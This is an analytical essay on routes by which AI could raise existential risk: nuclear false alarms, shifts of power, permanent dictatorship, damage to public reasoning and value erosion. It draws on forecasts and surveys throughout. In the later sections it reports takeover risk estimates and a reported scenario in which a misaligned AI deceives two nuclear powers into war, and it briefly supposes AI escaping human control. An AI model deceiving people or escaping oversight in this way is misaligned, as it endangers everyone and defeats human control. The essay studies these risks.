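People often suggest that New Zealand might survive, because it is remote and exports a lot of food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined how the country could feed itself if all trade stopped. In the most severe nuclear winter, its current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 71% short of what its people needed. The country could plant more of them, but it would need enough seed, fuel and machinery, which would be easier to arrange before a war.

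### When would a dictatorship count?

A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even with eight billion people alive, because the definition depends on what humanity can still achieve. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarise an older classification by Bostrom, in which an existential risk must threaten both almost everyone alive and future generations with the most severe harm possible. A permanent dictatorship in one country might not qualify if people in other countries could still flourish. A world constitution that nobody could change might not qualify either, if it protected people's freedom and let them improve their lives.

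There is no agreed number of years after which a regime counts as permanent. Taken literally, Ord's definition requires the loss to last for the whole future humanity could otherwise have had. If humanity lasted about a million years, as mammal species typically do, a thousand-year world dictatorship would take up 0.1% of that time. It would oppress about 40 generations, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if people later regained their freedom and could still achieve most of what they could have without it.

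A regime would have to be extraordinarily stable to last that long. For an even chance of surviving a million years, its risk of falling would have to stay at about 0.00007% a year, compared with about 0.07% for a thousand years.

Some of the definitions that Greaves surveys set a less strict test by measuring the loss in expected value. Suppose that a new world dictatorship has a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 1% chance of lasting a million. The first possibility contributes 990 years to its expected duration, and the second contributes 10,000. Most of the expected loss comes from the small chance that the dictatorship lasts a million years, so ordinary dictatorships, which last decades, are a poor guide to the size of that loss.

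A regime that lasted only a few centuries could still cause an existential catastrophe if it left humanity unable to cope with a new danger. For example, a government that punished scientists for reporting bad news might learn of a deadly engineered virus too late to prevent human extinction. Because extinction is permanent, this would be an existential catastrophe however long the regime had lasted.

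Gaining control of a population requires far fewer deaths than exterminating it. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory made this objection to RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory was arguing about an AI takeover, but human conquerors can use the same method. The example also shows that control can fall far short of lock-in, because Allied armies liberated the country within five years.

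### When temporary damage could become permanent

Societies can recover from manipulation and distrust. West Germany, for example, became a stable democracy within a generation of the end of Nazi rule. Damage to public reasoning would therefore contribute to existential risk only if it made another catastrophe more likely or harder to manage, or if it helped a permanent regime take or keep power.

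The pandemic example shows roughly how large the first effect could be. Suppose that distrust raised the chance of a failed response from 20% to 25% and changed nothing else. The risk of extinction would rise from 0.02% to 0.025%, an increase of one in 20,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to 400,000 deaths on average, not counting anyone who might live later. Preventing that increase would be worth a great deal of effort, even though almost every society with bad public debate would survive.

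If voters were badly misinformed for ten years, the damage could be permanent if governments decided during that time who would control the most powerful AI. Voters can usually correct the resulting mistakes later, but they might not get the chance if the winners used the AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

The same applies to competition. A company that skips safety tests for a year could cause an accident, but most accidents would not be existential catastrophes. People who give up leisure or privacy to keep up with rivals can regain them if the pressure eases or a law binds everyone. Value erosion would become existential if the pressure never eased, no authority could restrain it and the lost values were central to a good future. This could happen even while the economy grew, as in Bostrom's scenario of a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it.

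### What forecasters estimate

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most systematic estimates of extinction risk. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median answers. The expert answers on nuclear weapons and AI come from specialists in each subject.

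| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they put the chance of nuclear extinction more than seven times as high. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes each group expected to end in extinction. For nuclear war, that share is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, compared with about 20% and 25% for AI.

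The two groups debated for months and hardly converged. Nobody can yet check their forecasts for 2100, but some of their short-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Both thought an AI system was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but this happened in July of that year. The experts' forecasts were somewhat closer, but that doesn't show that they were better at judging the risk of extinction.

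Ord's figure of one in 1,000 for nuclear war falls between the two groups' estimates, but it covers collapse without recovery as well as extinction. Under the tournament's definition, a war that left 4,000 survivors would count as extinction even if they eventually rebuilt, while one that left a million would not, even if they could never rebuild.

In a later study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the institute asked about a smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Most such wars would fall far short of ending humanity.

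Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures, but for the danger from advanced AI as a whole. In one that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, with 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The answers include the risk of AI systems escaping human control, so they don't measure the risk from war, dictatorship or competition alone.

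Estimates for permanent dictatorship are much rarer, and Caplan described his 5% as a guess. A forecasting tournament on the subject would have to define when a regime counts as permanent, and no one could score the forecasts until long after the participants had died.

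## Does the case hold without superhuman agency?

Separating Dafoe's argument into premises makes it easier to see whether any step depends on superhuman agency:

1. AI changes a condition, such as how easily a state can find its rival's missile launchers or how much a government needs its workers.
2. The change makes some catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to.
3. The catastrophe could be existential, either directly or by leading to another one.
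4. None of these steps needs superhuman agency.

If all four are true, AI can raise existential risk without superhuman agency. But they have to be true of the same catastrophe. For example, facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China, but going from there to a permanent dictatorship includes a step that needs much more capable AI.

### How capable the AI would have to be

The table sorts what AI might do on each route by how capable it would need to be. The entries are rough judgments. "Something stronger" means AI well beyond human ability, whether or not it has its own goals.

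| Route | Systems in use now | Systems that can do most human work | Something stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability | Could contribute to a war by mistake or to fear of a first strike | Could make much larger arsenals affordable | Might find or stop nearly all of a major power's weapons |
| Shifts of power | Already add to rivalry over chips and computing power | Could shift power fast enough to tempt a state into preventive war | Might let one state conquer a nuclear-armed rival |
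| Lost labour and authoritarian rule | Help police find opponents and may reduce junior hiring | Could let rulers do without most workers and soldiers, and perhaps preserve their regime | Might overcome the rival states that stand in the way of worldwide rule |
| Damage to public reasoning | Can persuade people, mislead them and imitate other citizens | Could run whole influence campaigns without staff | Might manipulate leaders as reliably as voters |
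| Value erosion | Already put pressure on companies' safety promises | Could push people out of most economic and political decisions | Might replace people with more efficient minds |

All five routes begin with systems in use now. But a nuclear war started by mistake is the only case in the table where today's AI could contribute to billions of deaths, and it would probably not end humanity. Permanent dictatorship and extreme value erosion require the kinds of AI described in the last two columns. Damage to public reasoning matters here only as a risk factor.

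Even an argument about obedient AI replacing workers, with no takeover, relies on the kind of technology that makes people worry about one. AI that could do most human work might come close to superhuman agency, because some of that work takes years of planning. If such a system's goals turned out to differ from its owner's, it could try to take over.

In a permanent dictatorship, AI systems might go on enforcing a constitution for thousands of years after its authors died. The systems' goals would have come from people, but no living person could change them. Whether those goals would count as the systems' own is partly a matter of definition.

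A belief in superhuman AI may be enough to motivate preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states would have a reason to attack if they thought AGI would let a rival dominate the world.

The pair list preventive war among five catastrophic risks. The others are takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse of AGI, a gradual transfer of power to AI, and an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse. Because the five depend on different assumptions, rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. But the pair define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so a risk on the list need not be existential. Only the accumulation of disruptions could happen without AGI or a belief in it.

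### The causal graph

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a graph of how AI from 2022 and the following years could affect existential risk. The table lists the graph's main links.

| Link | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; fewer resources for other existential risks |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risks |
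| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risks; disinformation on social media |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | A stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Worse political decisions |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Worse political decisions; biological and environmental risks |
| Carbon emissions from training AI | AI itself | Environmental risks |

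Cybersecurity also appears in the graph, but it affects existential risk only by changing relations between states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively considered those relations especially important because they influence five of the six sources of risk, and relations between states and citizens less important because they influence only one. They called such comparisons "speculative at best", and counting links is a poor way to measure risk because a permanent world dictatorship and a small rise in carbon emissions each count as one link.

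Only the arms-race link leads directly to unaligned AGI, so removing unaligned AGI would barely change the graph, but it might change the total risk substantially. Suppose an arms race raised Ord's estimates for unaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war by a tenth each. The risk from unaligned AI would rise by one percentage point, from 10% to 11%, while the risk from engineered pandemics would rise by about a third of a point and that from nuclear war by a hundredth of a point. Unaligned AI would account for roughly three-quarters of the combined increase.

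The effects of AI shown in the graph are also much better documented than their consequences for existential risk. In 2021, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would make it pay for news. This showed how much pressure a technology company could put on a government, but not that any government had become worse at preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

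### Sudden catastrophe or accumulated damage

The graph shows separate links, but the damage could also build up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently limits its potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

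A simple model of cascading failures shows how society could become fragile without much visible warning. Suppose each failure, such as a power cut or a bank collapse, causes r further failures on average. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − r) failures, including itself. The total is two when r is 0.5, five when r is 0.8 and 20 when r is 0.95. Once r passes 1, failures can keep multiplying until most of the system has failed. These values are invented, and nobody has measured r for a whole society.

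Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Then a cyberattack using AI cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

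Nothing in this scenario is superintelligent, but its AI is more capable than the systems of 2026. The AI maintains and improves itself without much human help, and networks of hacked household devices act partly on their own. So although the scenario doesn't assume superhuman agency, it doesn't show that today's AI could cause such a collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that harm can spread across the world, but not that such harm would be permanent. Global connections also helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines.

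She also answers the complaint that the model is too complicated to predict anything. In her view, the complexity is realistic, and a network of regulators could watch for signs of instability in different parts of society, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she acknowledges that it is still an open question which signs they should look for.

### One chain across three routes

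The next table shows a more specific chain, from a shift of power through competition to nuclear war. The chain doesn't involve AI with goals of its own.

| Step | Reason to believe it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power around Taiwan | The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Neither government may expect a sudden shift |
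| Both rush AI into their warning and intelligence systems | In an experiment, players who fell behind in a race made more unsafe choices | Armed forces may be more careful with nuclear systems |
| An AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack, and a leader launches | False alarms have happened, and people can trust machines too much | Better AI might raise fewer false alarms |
| Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests, and billions starve | Climate and crop models predict this for a very large war | Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere |
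| The survivors never rebuild | They would have less accessible fuel and few specialised suppliers | They would also have books, tools and thousands of years to recover |

The last step has the least support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of both states rushing, a 2% chance that this leads to a nuclear war, and a 50% chance that the war causes a global famine. The chance of the famine would be one in 200. If the survivors then had a 1% chance of never recovering, the probability of the whole chain would be one in 20,000. A 10% chance would make it one in 2,000, and a 0.1% chance one in 200,000. Nobody has good grounds for choosing among these three chances of never recovering, so better evidence about the earlier steps would still leave the existential risk very uncertain.

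The routes could combine in other ways. If AI replaced many workers, they would find it harder to resist a government that watched them closely, and a misinformed public might not notice the danger until it was too late to vote against it. But the routes don't always make each other worse. A government with strict control over its media might find it easier to back down in a nuclear crisis, and fear of war could persuade rivals to slow an AI race.

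### AI might lower the same risks

AI might also reduce existential risk by preventing false alarms, speeding up vaccine research or talking people out of conspiracy theories. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen didn't try to estimate AI's net effect, so the five routes can't show that AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

But people can decide whether a particular harm is worth preventing without knowing AI's net effect on existential risk. Suppose AI added 0.3 percentage points to the risk in some ways and removed 0.4 points in others. It would make the world safer overall, but preventing the added 0.3 points would make it safer still.

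This reply is strongest when people can keep the benefit and remove the harm. For instance, a government could install better warning software and still pay officers to check it. The reply is weaker as an argument for slowing down all AI, because that would delay the benefits too.

### If almost everything is a risk factor

Ord warned that people could use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever work they already preferred. Dafoe accepted that taking more kinds of risk seriously makes it harder to set priorities, because there are more subjects to compare. He recommended building up many kinds of expertise, since nobody could know in advance which would matter most. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its written answers, such as training experts whom decision-makers trust.

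That is a good reason to have specialists in both nuclear command and labour markets, but it doesn't help a funder decide how many of each to support. Calling something an existential risk factor is most useful when it changes a decision. For surveillance, the label adds little if the recommendation is an ordinary privacy law, but more if it draws attention to a measure that matters mainly because it makes a bad outcome less likely to be permanent, such as limiting how long one leader can control a country's most powerful AI.

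### AI may not be what makes the difference

Democracy began to decline in many countries before police had reliable facial recognition, and nuclear warning systems raised false alarms long before machine learning. Both problems might continue in much the same way without AI.

Still, AI could add to a danger without being its main cause. Suppose AI raised the chance of a great-power war from 20% to 25%. If a war then happened, there would be only about a one in five chance (5 ÷ 25) that it would not have happened without AI, and historians might never be able to tell. The extra five percentage points of risk would still be worth removing.

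The objection is still a good one wherever nobody has shown that AI raised the risk. Experiments can isolate AI's effect on political opinions, but this is much harder to do outside the laboratory. The Chinese study of facial recognition and unrest probably comes closest to doing so.

### Can ordinary institutions adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies can keep control of AI with mostly familiar methods. By "normal" they mean comparable to important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between advances in AI research, the development of useful products, and changes in how people work, which happen more slowly than the other two. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise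 the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give governments time to regulate it and society time to become more resilient. They share many of Dafoe's worries, including inequality, surveillance and loss of trust, and they compare these with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. But they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

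The modest share of businesses using AI in 2026 fits their account, but their analysis leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about nuclear war. Institutions also learn largely from failures they survive. Flying became safer partly because investigators could study each crash, but a country might not survive a nuclear war to learn from it. Institutions in dictatorships could also adapt, by using AI to keep the regime in power.

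### If misaligned superintelligence comes first

Some researchers think an AI takeover could happen within a few years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI, put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%. If they are right, slow value erosion or a gradual loss of workers' power may not have time to become an existential threat.

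These other dangers would still matter if no takeover happened. If the chance of a takeover were 30%, we would have a 70% chance of having to deal with them later. But a problem that might take 50 years to develop can usually wait longer than one that might arrive in five. Near-term superintelligence is therefore a good reason to give some of the five routes lower priority, but not to ignore them.

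Competition between developers still matters because it could make an AI takeover more likely. Better protection against false alarms could also help, whether they come from faulty software or deliberate deception. In one scenario Hindustan Times describes, a misaligned AI system tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. A government that checked its warnings carefully would be harder to fool.

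### How researchers divide their concern

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the answers of the 75 who replied. The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursued the wrong goals. War made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI each received a median of between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%.

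The respondents disagreed widely, and at least one gave each scenario 70% or more. Most had little confidence in their own answers. The scenarios could overlap, and Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. The answers don't measure how likely any of these catastrophes is, because the question assumed one had already happened.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran its newest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and it analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were this concerned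 about authoritarian control, growing inequality and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Someone can be very worried about fake videos without thinking they could end humanity, so these figures don't show that researchers expect false information to cause more existential risk than misaligned AI. In a separate question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Hanania's figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the median answer was 10%, but a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. The question didn't distinguish a takeover from war or dictatorship.

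Respondents may also differ from researchers who didn't reply, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly different version of the extinction question before it began. Their average answer was about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers in 2023.

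Other studies have also found concern about the modest routes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Random choice would have given each risk about 12.5%. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers often worried about power becoming concentrated and AI progress speeding up in secret. But 20 of the 25 also named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so concern about power doesn't imply doubt about superhuman AI.

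### What more autonomous AI changes

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures autonomy by how long a software task would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% chance of success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Experts and superforecasters both expected that length to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

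This progress means there is less need to make the argument without superhuman agency. Someone who considered autonomous AI far-fetched in 2020 needed a different reason to worry about existential risk, but would now have much more evidence that AI can carry out long tasks on its own. Superhuman agency is still a separate and disputed assumption, because completing a day's programming for a user is very different from pursuing goals against people's wishes with superhuman skill.

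Leaving superhuman agency out of the argument is still useful for finding policies that people can support whether or not they expect a takeover, such as keeping human checks on nuclear warnings. But going further and treating AI as a passive tool would be a mistake. A military planner who assumed that AI would only answer questions might overlook what it could do if someone gave it a goal and network access.
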